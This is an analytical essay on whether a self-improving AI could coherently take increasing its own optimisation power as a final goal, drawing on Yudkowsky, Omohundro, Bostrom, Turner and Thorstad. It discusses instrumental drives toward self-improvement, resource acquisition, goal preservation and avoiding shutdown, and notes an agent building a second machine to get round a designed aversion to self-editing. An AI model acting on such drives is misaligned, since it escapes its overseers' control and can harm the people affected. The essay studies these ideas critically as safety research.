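# Can a self-improving optimiser have the goal of increasing its own optimisation power?

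## Optimisers, their power, and the question of coherence

An optimiser is a system that reliably steers the world towards outcomes ranked high in some ordering. A chess program, for example, ranks won games highest, and a route planner ranks short journeys highest. Some optimisers can also improve their ability to steer, by rewriting their own code or designing the system that will replace them. They normally do this to serve some further purpose, but we can also imagine a system whose only goal is to become a better optimiser. Whether that description makes sense depends on what counts as a goal.

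Suppose a program can read, test and replace its own code, and its makers have given it a single instruction, "become a better optimiser". It finds two possible rewrites of itself but can adopt only one. The first would make it much better at planning delivery routes and somewhat worse at designing medicines, and the second would do the reverse. A haulage firm's program would choose the first and a drug company's the second, but this program has only its instruction, which does not obviously favour either. The instruction may be empty, ambiguous between many different goals, or a roundabout way of asking for something simpler, such as more computers.

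### Goals, means and self-improvement

An optimiser's target is the ranking of outcomes by which we judge its success. Decision theorists often write a target as a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. When an agent is unsure what its actions will lead to, it calculates each action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability under that action and adding up the products. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) gives the example of someone whose sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death utility 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't, so the two actions have expected utilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and the sibling gives her the penicillin.

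The sibling in this story wants to give the sister penicillin only to save her life. If the sibling came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, that wish would vanish, although the utility function had not changed. Giving penicillin is therefore an instrumental goal, which an agent wants because it helps achieve something else. The sister's life is a final goal, which the agent wants for its own sake (Yudkowsky's word is "terminal"). In the formalism, final goals are in the utility function and instrumental goals are in the agent's beliefs about what leads to what. An instrumental goal is a planning shortcut, and a sensible planner drops it when it no longer serves the final goal. Yudkowsky gives the example that people who want to drive somewhere want to get into the car, but do not rip the door off with a steam shovel to get in.

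For most agents, better optimisation is a means, like the penicillin. The drug company's program has a first-order goal, meaning a goal about the world that does not mention the program's own optimisation power, and it has reason to become a better planner only so far as better planning yields more medicines. The program with the single instruction has a reflexive goal, meaning that it wants its own optimisation power as an end. A reflexive goal is easy to write down, but it is harder to say what an agent with that goal wants.

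The classic account of self-improving machines leaves this question open. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (I. J. Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concludes that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good's argument is about what the machine could do, and he mentions motive only in an aside. He recalls a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to be put out of a job. He thinks this obstacle could be overcome, since the machine could improve itself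 gradually, by acquiring new equipment, until it was unrecognisable.

Only some of the changes a program makes to itself are improvements of the kind Good had in mind. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes three levels of self-modification. Some viruses rewrite their own code just to escape detection, without getting better at anything. Other programs improve by tuning their own settings, but with diminishing returns. A compiler that optimises programs for speed can optimise itself, gaining perhaps 20% on the first pass, 3% on the next, and soon nothing. Recursive self-improvement requires the system to also get better at improving itself. Engineering a faster type of memory would count under this definition, but buying more memory would not.

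After enough rounds of self-improvement, little of the original code may remain, so it is unclear what the "self" refers to. Yampolskiy suggests treating the process as building a successor, a different system that is better at achieving the original's goals. He adds that in general-purpose software a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, which makes it hard to claim that the new version is an improvement at all. The program with the two rewrites has this problem, and the original's goals cannot be used to judge the rewrites, because its only goal was to improve.

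### Measuring optimisation power

It would help if one could compare the two rewrites by a number. Yudkowsky proposed one in *Optimization* (2008) and developed it a few weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The procedure needs a space of possible outcomes, a way of measuring the size of any part of that space (for a finite list, counting will do), and the optimiser's ranking. One observes the outcome that the optimiser achieved and collects every outcome that ranks at least as high. Dividing the size of that collection by the size of the whole space gives the chance that a random draw would have done as well. The power, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

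power = −log₂ (size of the set of outcomes ranked at least as high as the one achieved ÷ size of the whole space)

A panel of ten switches, each on or off, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. Suppose settings with more switches on rank higher. An optimiser that turns on all ten achieves the best of the 1,024 settings and scores 10 bits. With nine on, eleven settings are at least as good (the ten with nine on, and the one with all ten), and the score falls to about 6.5 bits. With five on, a typical result of setting the switches by coin toss, the score is about 0.7 bits. Each additional bit halves the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good, so at 20 bits that fraction is about one in a million.

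A single result may be luck, so a system's optimisation power is better understood as how well it can reach outcomes that rank high on a given target. Yudkowsky sketches an extension in this direction, which replaces the bare ranking with a utility function and measures what share of all possible plans has an expected utility at least as high as that of the plan the system chose. The score also ignores the time and resources spent. One reader of *Optimization* objected that the "best" method is then usually to try every possibility in turn. Yudkowsky suggested dividing the power by the resources used, which gives something closer to intelligence. Even for a fixed target, a "better optimiser" can therefore mean one that achieves more bits of optimisation or one that achieves more bits per unit of resources.

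That last matter is the serious one, because the formula takes the ranking as an input. With all ten switches on, the panel can score 10 bits, 1 bit or 0 bits, depending on the ranking. If fewer switches on is better, all 1,024 settings rank at least as high as the actual one, and the score is 0 bits. If only the leftmost switch matters, half of all settings do as well, and the score is 1 bit. The sizes assigned to outcomes matter too, since Yudkowsky intends them to describe what would have happened without any optimiser. If each switch had a 90% chance of coming on by itself, all ten would come on about 35% of the time, and the 10-bit score would fall to about 1.5 bits.

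None of this is a problem for a program with a first-order goal, because the goal supplies the ranking, and the formula then gives a number that the program can try to raise. A program told only to "become a better optimiser" has no ranking from which to calculate that number. Most of the difficulty with the reflexive goal comes from this lack of a ranking, and some later measures are meant to solve it by not using a target.

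### Three senses of "coherent"

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goals could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He allows for weak constraints, such as that a self-modifying mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The philosopher Nick Land rejects the thesis outright. Even if the thesis is true, it applies only to final goals, so it doesn't help us decide whether a given string of words expresses one.

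"Coherent" can mean several things when applied to a goal, and arguments about the reflexive goal go wrong when they switch between these meanings. A goal is well-defined if its description picks out one ranking of outcomes. "Count the grains of sand on Boracay", one of Bostrom's examples, comes close, but "become a better optimiser" appears to leave open whether to get better at finding routes or at finding medicines. A programmer who chooses a ranking will get a program that works, but the goal's description won't have specified that ranking.

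A goal is consistent if the preferences that make it up contain no cycles and a utility function can represent them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the standard example of a cycle. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples will pay a little for each swap, and after three swaps will have the original fruit and less money. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that an agent who foresees all the offers would stop trading partway through. It then gives a different sequence of offers in which even a foresighted agent with cyclic preferences pays a penny it could have kept. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that a utility function can represent any preferences over a countable set of outcomes if they are complete, meaning that the agent prefers one of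 any two outcomes or is indifferent between them, and transitive, which rules out cycles. For choices between gambles, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires further conditions, including that mixing two options with the same third option should not reverse the preference between them.

A goal is stable if an agent that has it would choose to keep it when able to rewrite itself. Most goals are stable in this sense. An agent that wants medicines will expect more of them if its later versions want them too. This gives it a reason to protect its final goals, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. But he notes that an agent might adopt a new goal so that others can trust it to keep an agreement, or delete part of its utility function because storing it takes more resources than it is worth. An agent might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the type of agent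 that is motivated by compassion. Such a goal can be perfectly clear and still direct the agent to replace it.

Besides questioning its coherence, one might suspect that the reflexive goal is a simpler goal in disguise. Reducing it to a simpler goal requires showing that agents with either goal would make the same choices in every situation they could face, including unusual ones. If the program always did what a hoarder of computers would do, for example, we could describe its choices fully without mentioning optimisation. Yudkowsky's essay on terminal values contains a failed reduction of this kind, in which a philosopher claims that a mother who helps her son really wants only her own happiness. The two goals recommend the same acts on most days, but not when she pushes him out of the path of a truck and dies. The philosopher then replies that she must have valued that choice above the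 others. This protects the theory from the counterexample but leaves it empty, because one could say the same about any choice.

### Why consistency is a weak test

The philosopher's manoeuvre has an exact counterpart in decision theory. An agent's policy is the rule that fixes what it does after each possible history of observations and actions. Given an agent's policy, Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* defines a utility function U over a history h and an action a: U(h, a) = 1 if the policy selects action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent scores 1 at every step and would score less if it departed from its policy, so it maximises U. This holds for any policy, so even an agent that sits idle or twitches on the floor maximises its own U.

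Even the fruit trader counts as coherent if outcomes include the history that led up to them. The cycle arose because the only outcomes were holding an apple, a pear or a quince. With history included, a quince after three trades is a different outcome from a quince at the start, so the trader can consistently prefer the later one.

Describing outcomes more finely is sometimes justified. In the textbook's example, a mother with one treat would rather toss a coin for it than give it outright to either of her two children. No utilities for "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it" can produce that preference, because the value of the toss is the average of the two and cannot exceed both. Her preference is still reasonable, and the conflict disappears if a fair procedure counts as part of the outcome. But the axioms set no limit on how finely outcomes can be described. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization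 and Optimization* (2022) concludes from this that expected utility theory, without some added restriction on complexity, predicts almost nothing about what an agent will do. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) makes the same point with a simpler example, a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. Anything counts as an agent that maximises this function, so the description makes no substantive predictions.

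Katja Grace, the primary author of the AI Impacts page, argues, however, that agents which become more consistent will usually also become more recognisably goal-directed, because inconsistency is wasteful. A company that has three chief executives in succession, each with a different plan, wastes much of its effort undoing its own work. This seems right for agents that start with ordinary wants, such as money or points in a game, and make those wants more consistent. But the argument assumes that the agent already wants something, and becoming more consistent cannot give a goal to a program that started without one.

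A stricter test is whether attributing a goal to a system helps anyone predict it. The economist Robin Hanson commented under *Optimization* that one might explain any behaviour as optimising some preferences unless the prior on possible preferences is narrow enough. Yudkowsky replied that a statement of what a system wants and how powerful it is must shorten the description of what the system does next by at least the statement's own length. There is no reason to say that a coin that always lands heads wants heads, since "it always lands heads" is shorter.

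The test matters for optimisation power as much as for goals. *Measuring Optimization Power* considers thirty coin flips that give a random-looking string, and asks how one knows that no mind wanted exactly that string. Someone who writes the ranking after seeing the result can put that string alone at the top, which gives the coin a score of 30 bits, the most that thirty flips allow. The same holds for any series of flips and any setting of the switches. A program told to "become a better optimiser", and allowed to choose its ranking afterwards, would therefore get a perfect score whatever it did, and no rewrite could improve that score.

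## How an ordinary goal leads to a drive for more optimisation power

A program with a first-order goal can rank its possible rewrites, and it also has a reason to look for good ones. Steve Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008) is the best-known statement of this reason. An agent with a goal takes the actions it expects to serve that goal best, and some of the actions available to it change its own software or hardware. Most actions have their effect once, but a change to the agent affects everything it does afterwards. Because the benefits last so long, Omohundro concludes that almost all AIs will be strongly motivated to find and make such changes.

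In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of a robot that only wants to win at chess. A more efficient search algorithm would help it in every later game. But a rewrite that subtly altered its goal would do harm for just as long, so the robot also has reason to study its own design carefully before changing anything. Omohundro doubts that designers could prevent this self-improvement by giving the robot an aversion to editing its own code, because it might then build a second machine to run the improved program.

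Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Such a drive is an instrumental goal that follows from many different final goals. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests a psychological urge. People with very different aims have reason to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

The argument applies only to agents that can consider changing themselves. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay on a Utrecht University website, objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined, so it would make no sense for the program to pursue that goal outside that space. This is right about a program that chooses between legal chess moves, since rewriting the search algorithm isn't one of them. But Omohundro's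 robot has the goal of winning games in the world, and its options include whatever it can do there. The objection shows that much existing software lacks the drive, but not that every possible program must lack it.

### When improving first pays

Self-improvement takes time and resources that the agent could have spent directly on its goal. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes this as a one-time use of resources in exchange for a benefit that lasts for the rest of the system's life.

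Suppose an agent wants to make as many doses of a medicine as it can in ten periods. Its capacity starts at 1. In each period it can either build, which doubles its capacity, or harvest, which yields as many doses as its capacity. It should do all its building first, because an agent with capacity C gets C doses if it harvests and then builds, but 2C doses if it builds and then harvests, and it ends with capacity 2C either way. The only remaining choice is k, the number of periods to spend building, which gives a total of 2ᵏ × (10 − k) doses.

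| Periods spent building | Final capacity | Doses harvested |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 32 | 160 |
| 7 | 128 | 384 |
| 8 | 256 | 512 |
| 9 | 512 | 512 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0 |

The agent can get at most 512 doses, by building for eight or nine periods. If n periods remain, harvesting in all of them gives nC doses, while building once and then harvesting gives 2C(n − 1). Building first is therefore better when more than two periods remain and equally good when two remain. In the last period, only harvesting gives any doses.

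An agent that wanted only capacity would build for all ten periods and end with a capacity of 1,024 and no medicine. But for the first eight periods it would do exactly what the medicine-maker does, so someone who watched only those periods could not tell which goal the agent had.

Doubling is a generous rate of improvement. If building multiplies capacity by g, it is worthwhile only when the number of periods left, n, is greater than g ÷ (g − 1). For upgrades of 10% that means more than eleven periods, so an agent with ten periods left would start harvesting at once. Risk also makes building worthwhile less often. If each attempt to double has a 40% chance of wrecking the agent for good, building multiplies expected capacity by only 1.2 and is worthwhile only while more than six periods remain.

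Bostrom's version of the argument covers more than self-improvement. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, better technology, more resources and cognitive enhancement, meaning improved rationality and intelligence. Cognitive enhancement is useful for so many goals because better thinking tends to lead to better decisions, whatever the agent is trying to achieve.

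Bostrom allows many exceptions for cognitive enhancement, including several where the benefit doesn't justify the resources required. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. Information that will never affect an agent's decisions is useless to it. Even inconsistent beliefs may not be worth correcting. A bookmaker could exploit them with a series of bets, but an agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, loses little by keeping them. Bostrom also gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

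Other exceptions come from the content of the goal or from the agent's dealings with others. An agent may want to remain ignorant of certain facts, or it may gain by being visibly unable to go back on a commitment. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds two more cases. In one, the agent's goal is to be as unintelligent as possible. In the other, two AIs share a goal, and the weaker one may decide to destroy itself and leave everything to the stronger. A first-order goal gives an agent reason to want the goal pursued well, which usually gives it reason to improve itself, but the second case shows that self-improvement is only one way to get the goal pursued well.

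At the other extreme, Bostrom describes an agent for which enhancement would be worth almost any sacrifice. Its goals are fairly unbounded, and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence, which might let it shape the future as it prefers.

### Endless postponement

The medicine-maker stops building because its time is running out. Without a deadline, there may be no best time to stop. Suppose that the agent can go on forever but discounts each later period by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a dose in the next period is worth γ doses now. The factor might express impatience, or the chance that the agent survives from one period to the next. Building for k periods and harvesting ever after is then worth

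(2γ)ᵏ ÷ (1 − γ)

because capacity doubles k times, the wait costs k rounds of discounting, and the harvests that follow add up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1 ÷ (1 − γ).

If 2γ is less than 1, the agent should harvest at once. If 2γ is more than 1, each extra period of building increases the total. With γ at 0.9, harvesting from the start is worth 10 doses, harvesting after ten periods of building is worth about 3,570, and harvesting after twenty is worth about 1.3 million. No stopping date is best, because the next one is always better. If the agent decides each period by comparing "start harvesting now" with "start one period later", it will build forever, which is worth nothing. It will then act exactly like the agent that wants only capacity, although its goal is still to make medicine.

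The result depends on capacity doubling without end. With γ at 0.9, an upgrade is worth waiting for only if it raises capacity by more than about 11%. The self-optimising compiler's gain falls below that on its second pass, so it should optimise itself once and then start its ordinary work. Physics may also limit growth. Bostrom notes that an agent expanding through space cannot travel faster than light, which restricts the growth of its resources to a polynomial rate. If capacity grew as the cube of the time elapsed, for example, waiting would stop being worthwhile after about 28 periods. The agent would then stop postponing the harvest, but it might still expand. It could harvest with most of its resources and send out probes with the rest, and Bostrom points out that discounting reduces the present value of the resources a future probe will use as much as the present value of what it will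 bring back.

The procrastination paradox is a related puzzle about self-modifying agents. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent whose goal is that a certain button be pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice again with the same source code. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have found an argument that a still later self will. It concludes that the button will be pressed in both cases, so it waits. Every later self reasons in the same way, and the button is never pressed.

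This agent and the endless builder fail for different reasons. The builder has no best plan, because each further delay is an improvement. The button is worth the same whenever the agent presses it, so pressing it at any time would be a perfect plan. The agent never presses it because it reasons badly, in particular by trusting its successors' reasoning too much.

Fallenstein and Soares show how this happens in a model where an agent departs from a default action only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. To approve a successor that works in the same way, the agent has to assume that whatever its successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, this includes assuming that its own axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so it can prove anything, including that it is fine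 to wait to press the button. Without the assumption, the agent presses the button but cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

One partial solution is a ladder of theories, each trusting only the one below it, so an agent that starts on the seventh rung can justify only seven rewrites. In the online discussion *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a contributor argues that any chain of successors that must end avoids the paradox, since the faulty proof has an inductive step but no base case. Endless chains are harder to handle. Yudkowsky (2013) describes a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about infinite series of theories in which each proves the next one sound. Such theories can be true only of "nonstandard" number systems, which contain extra numbers beyond all the ordinary ones. In these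 systems, "the button goes down at some step" can be true even if nobody presses it at step 1, 2, 3 or any other ordinary step.

An endless chain can still work if each theory proves the next one sound only for a narrower class of statements. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of statements about everything up to a given time, such as that the AI has not destroyed the world by then. To use this result, they discount the future and restrict the utility of each step to between 0 and 1. The same two restrictions would solve the endless builder's problem. If no period can be worth more than 1, everything from period k onwards is worth at most γᵏ ÷ (1 − γ) today. That amount shrinks towards zero as k grows, so a long enough wait must lose more utility than it gains.

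### From one goal to most goals

Omohundro and Bostrom make a claim about most goals, not only a single known goal like the medicine-maker's, and several theorems are attempts to make it precise. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model a universe divided into regions. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and tries to maximise the sum. It can use resources from one region, including technology, in another. Suppose it doesn't care what happens in some region, and could run a project there that returns all the resources it uses and sometimes produces more. Running the project with resources it isn't using elsewhere cannot make the outcome worse by the agent's values. If the extra resources would allow a better result elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.

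In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published a theorem about how many possible goals favour keeping options open. Their agent moves between states that carry rewards, and the power of a state is, roughly, how well the agent could expect to do from there, given uncertainty about what the rewards are. They show that for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, the agent does best by going where more options remain. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so relatively few of the shuffles favour it.

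The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that such theorems prove much less than the claim people have used them to support, which is that a wide range of AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He says they establish other conclusions, such as that agents prefer to keep their options open. He also objects that the agents are supposed to be intelligent enough to overpower humanity, yet are modelled as simple reward-maximisers with no moral understanding or motivation. He adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about what designers will do, and that some of the dangers they identify may have easy technical fixes.

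Much of this concerns how much power an agent would seek and at whose expense, which the medicine example leaves open. But Thorstad also distinguishes between something being useful for a goal and an agent pursuing it, and this distinction directly affects the drive to self-improve. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The medicine-maker had no second goal that could hold it back. Suppose now that each doubling destroys something the agent values as much as 63 doses. Eight doublings would yield 512 doses but destroy the equivalent of 504, a net gain of 8, which is less than the 10 it would get by harvesting from the start. Every other plan that includes building does worse, so the agent never improves itself.

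Thorstad's best argument, which is against counting goals, replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If the network is large enough, Turner's theorem implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most ways of shuffling the rewards among states. A defender of the theorem could answer that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but a defender who gives it can no longer rely on counting states, which is what made shutdown look unattractive. The defender could instead accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could make those agents harmless by offering it to them.

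Turner and Prasad Tadepalli conjecture that different reward settings would train different internal goals into advanced systems, and that most settings would still produce a system that seeks power. Thorstad answers that this goes well beyond what they have proved. He also considers the reply that designers will find it hard to specify the right goals or build in the right restraints. He accepts that this could be true but says that the theorems don't show it, so it needs a separate argument. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their model is not meant to be surprising, and that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

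Dreamland seems to show that the number of reward functions favouring an action is a poor guide to what agents will do. Thorstad also cites J. Dmitri Gallow, who finds that if we assume little about an agent's designers, we can expect it only to tend to keep its options open, keep its present goals and leave less of the future to chance, not to improve itself. Neither point affects whether self-improvement would serve an agent whose goal and circumstances we know. Thorstad himself says it would be no surprise if artificial agents sought power in the sense of being better placed to achieve their goals. The argument for a drive towards more optimisation power is therefore strongest when it considers each goal separately and includes the drawbacks of self-improvement.

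### Where the drive stops

For most agents, the choice between improvement and direct work will be less all-or-nothing than in the medicine example. Omohundro proposes a "resource balance principle", under which an agent should divide its resources so that adding a little more to any use would increase expected utility by the same amount. An agent that follows this principle improves itself until another hour of improvement would serve its goal no better than another hour of direct work.

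Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, derives the same kind of stopping point for an imaginary AI that wants to make paperclips. The AI can invest resources in technology that lets it extract more resources, with diminishing returns. It should stop investing when one more unit would bring back only one more unit. If investing θ units lets it extract 20√θ units in total, its best choice is to invest 100, which yields 200 and leaves 100 for paperclips. An AI that wanted the best possible technology for its own sake would invest 400, extract 400, and have nothing left.

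An agent with a modest goal may keep seeking resources even after it seems to have reached that goal. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check its count, and then to check again. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the agent would continue if it gave up nothing to get the resources and had no better use for them. The drive ends when the benefit to the goal no longer outweighs what the agent gives up, which may never happen if it gives up nothing.

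An agent that seeks power as a means to another goal does not come to value power for its own sake, however long the drive lasts. The LessWrong page *Instrumental convergence* compares confusing the two to concluding that everyone on an aeroplane must enjoy buying plane tickets, since nobody can board without one. In one case in Gans's model, the difference affects what an agent does. He assumes that the paperclip AI can gain power, meaning the ability to take resources from others, only by switching on a specialist AI whose sole goal is power. The specialist would use everything it took to acquire more power and hand nothing back, so the paperclip AI leaves it switched off. The paperclip AI would switch on an AI that specialises in research, because it could still withhold resources from that one.

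Power in Gans's sense is narrower than optimisation power, but similar reasoning applies to the medicine-maker. It wants a more capable successor only if the successor will make medicine, because a successor that wanted only capacity would never make any. Gans accepts that his result may fail if an AI can improve itself directly and commit its later versions to its original goal, but he leaves open whether an AI could do this.

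## Turning the means into the end

The medicine-maker would be making a mistake by its own standards if it started to want capacity for its own sake. But in 2007 and 2008, two people in discussions with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* recommended something close to this. They thought the final goals people usually name, such as happiness, are arbitrary, and preferred aims that almost any agent would find useful.

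### Two proposals

A commenter known as Roko independently made much the same observation as Omohundro. He wrote U for a utility function and I(U) for whatever becomes useful to someone who has it, and noticed that very different choices of U give similar results for I(U). Progress in physics, engineering and economics allows more people to live, so it helps whether U is the number of living people with red hair or the number of prayers said to Zeus. That progress depends on knowledge and creativity, and Roko added freedom and diversity because nobody can predict where the next great idea will come from. He thought that even an agent that wanted only paperclips would value all of these as means.

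Roko called the items on this list "Universal Instrumental Values" and proposed adopting them as final goals, because he thought this would make ethics more objective. The later items look doubtful even as means. Diversity, for example, is useful to a paperclip-maker only if its ideas come from groups of people, and a machine that could do its own research might have no use for people.

Richard Hollerith's proposed "goal system zero" has only two parts. The first is to make the process that carries out the agent's goals more secure and robust, for instance by sending machines away from Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. The second is to improve the model of reality available to that process, mainly through physics and cosmology. In *All of Richard_Hollerith2's Comments + Replies*, Hollerith writes that he has very few ultimate ends and values friendship as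 a means to an end.

Judging by his view of bad futures, he appears to rank futures largely by how much they leave possible. He wrote that the most evil aim he had been able to imagine was piling as much matter as possible into supermassive black holes, because the matter would stay that way until the end of time. Suffering seemed unimportant to him by comparison, partly because it passes and leaves the future as bright as before.

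The two proposals differ in both the goal and the method of choosing it. Roko asks what many agents would pursue, and his list includes social conditions such as freedom. Hollerith looks for a goal with a short description, and his goal system zero does not mention people. It is much closer to the reflexive goal, since half of it concerns the agent's ability to carry out its goals. Both men recommended a goal, whereas Nick Land later made the stronger claim that advanced minds could have no other kind of ultimate end.

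### Which agents, and whose capability?

Yudkowsky replied to Roko in August 2008 and began by addressing the word "universal". Whatever a green button does, one can describe a mind whose utility function depends only on not pressing it, so there is no button that all possible minds would press. Most minds might press a button that gave them free energy, but "most" has no meaning here until someone assigns a weight to each possible mind. Thorstad used the same freedom when he added the many states of Dreamland to the count.

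Roko also needed a rule for which means belong on the list. He had included creativity but left out driving a car, even though nearly every agent finds it useful to travel. Yudkowsky suspected him of noticing only the means that people happen to find attractive. One commenter added a more sinister example that Roko had omitted, destroying all agents with rival aims, which would also help with many goals. Another replied that this is rarely worth the resources it would take.

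These objections raise a problem of coherence only for Roko's recipe. "Whatever most agents pursue as a means" isn't well-defined without fixed weights and categories, because it doesn't pick out one list. Yudkowsky accepts that the question has a single answer once these are fixed. Someone who wants to know more physics can state that goal directly, without counting how many minds pursue it.

A more serious ambiguity had already come up on Roko's own blog. A commenter named Carl imagined one agent that wants as much pleasure as possible and another that wants as much suffering as possible. Each wants more capability for agents of its own kind, and would accept a fall in total capability if that served its ends. Suppose each has ten computers, and an event would give the first agent five more and destroy three of the second's. The first would welcome this and the second would not, although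 both want "more computers".

Roko answered that he had meant each agent considered in isolation. This restores the agreement, but only on a sentence containing the word "my". To make that sentence into a goal for everyone, Roko would have to say whose capability counts. If each agent is to increase its own, there are as many goals as agents. If the total counts, the goal is well-defined, but most agents no longer pursue it as a means. The pleasure-lover, for example, would be willing to reduce the total by wrecking its rival's machines.

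### Driving with nowhere to go

Yudkowsky next argues that a means is no longer worth pursuing when its purpose disappears. Driving is useful for getting chocolate, attending dinner parties, and even buying and manufacturing more cars. Someone who made driving a final goal for that reason would drive around without a destination. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes a shopper who sensibly treats driving only as a means. The shopper is about to leave for the supermarket when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, so the shopper stays home and orders a chocolate pizza by phone.

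The aimless driver's goal is coherent, even if it seems foolish. "Drive as many kilometres as possible" ranks outcomes by a number, so the preferences contain no cycles, and the driver can act on it, for example by taking the ring road and avoiding traffic jams. The driver has merely stopped valuing driving for the original reason, so a hundred kilometres around the ring road now count for as much as a hundred kilometres on the way to friends. That is a good reason not to adopt the goal, but it doesn't show that nobody could have it.

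Driving passes the test because we can measure kilometres without knowing where anyone wanted to go. Some other means can't be measured without knowing the goal. Hollerith defines a resource as something that an agent can use towards several goals, and that is no longer available for the others once the agent has used it for one. He points out that whether something is a resource therefore depends on the agent's ultimate goal. An agent can want as many computers as possible, or as many tonnes of steel. But an agent that wants "as many resources as possible" can't know what to collect unless it also has some other goal.

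Optimisation power is like resources in this respect, because its formula takes a ranking as an input. Removing the destination therefore undermines the reflexive goal more than it undermines driving, although Yudkowsky did not aim his example at that goal.

### Counting the same value twice

Yudkowsky also complained that turning a means into an end double-counts expected utility. This complaint relies on his earlier essay, which distinguishes the utility of outcomes from the expected utility of actions. Although both are numbers, he treats them as separate data types, so a program that tried to convert an expected utility into a utility would stop with an error.

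Suppose the medicine-maker can get a computer that it expects to yield five extra doses. It should be willing to give up anything less than five doses for it. If it would have to give up six, it would end up one dose worse off, so it declines. Now suppose that it notices how useful computers are and gives each one a final value equal to five doses. It still expects the five extra doses, so it now values the computer at ten doses and gives up six to get it. It ends up with one dose fewer than if it had never changed its values.

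This is plainly a mistake by the standards of an agent that wants only medicine. But the new preferences are consistent, since they amount to maximising the number of doses plus five times the number of computers. A collector who had always liked both medicine and computers could have the same preferences without counting anything twice. The objection is that the agent arrived at them by taking a number that already stood for future doses and adding it to the doses themselves.

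The objection also assumes that the agent keeps its original goal. Roko wanted to get all his final goals from his list, and Hollerith wanted very few final goals. An agent that replaced medicine with computers would count only the computers, and count them once. It would give up any number of doses for one more computer. To an agent that wants to make medicine, this is far worse than double-counting, but it is a different fault, and again a reason not to make the change.

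Hollerith agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger. He called it "adding a false terminal value", and gave the example of the aliens who eat their own young in a novella by Yudkowsky. Hollerith thought this could have been a reasonable means when the alternative was severe and chronic overpopulation, but that it should have remained a means.

There is one way to reconcile this with goal system zero. Hollerith also wrote that none of the goals people now advocate deserves to override all others, and that we must search for one that does. Greater security and better physics might then be the right things to pursue until the search succeeds. Until it found such a goal, an agent that thought this way would look just like one with goal system zero as its final goal. It would then use everything it had built to pursue the new goal, while the other agent would carry on as before. However, Hollerith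 elsewhere gives some intrinsic value to improving our model of reality, which does not fit this reading.

### Why should universality matter?

Yudkowsky's main argument is that the appeal to universality is itself a preference. Roko was moved by the thought that most agents pursue something as a means, but a paperclip-maker would see no reason in this to change its goals. Yudkowsky compared Roko with the Pebblesorters, imaginary creatures who care only about whether heaps contain a prime number of pebbles. They object to a heap of 91 because 91 is 7 times 13. That fact is as objective as any and true at all times and places, but most of us would still ask why it matters whether a heap is prime. Yudkowsky thought Roko should likewise ask why it matters whether a goal is universally useful.

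Roko first objected to the standard he thought Yudkowsky was using, that a moral theory is objectively right only if every possible computer program would agree with it. He argued that no theory could meet this standard, since one can always write a program that prints "I disagree". Roko thought that other criteria, rooted in reality, might still single out certain values. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on the standard Roko rejected. Even if exactly one set of values met a criterion rooted in reality, an agent would need a prior reason to care about that criterion.

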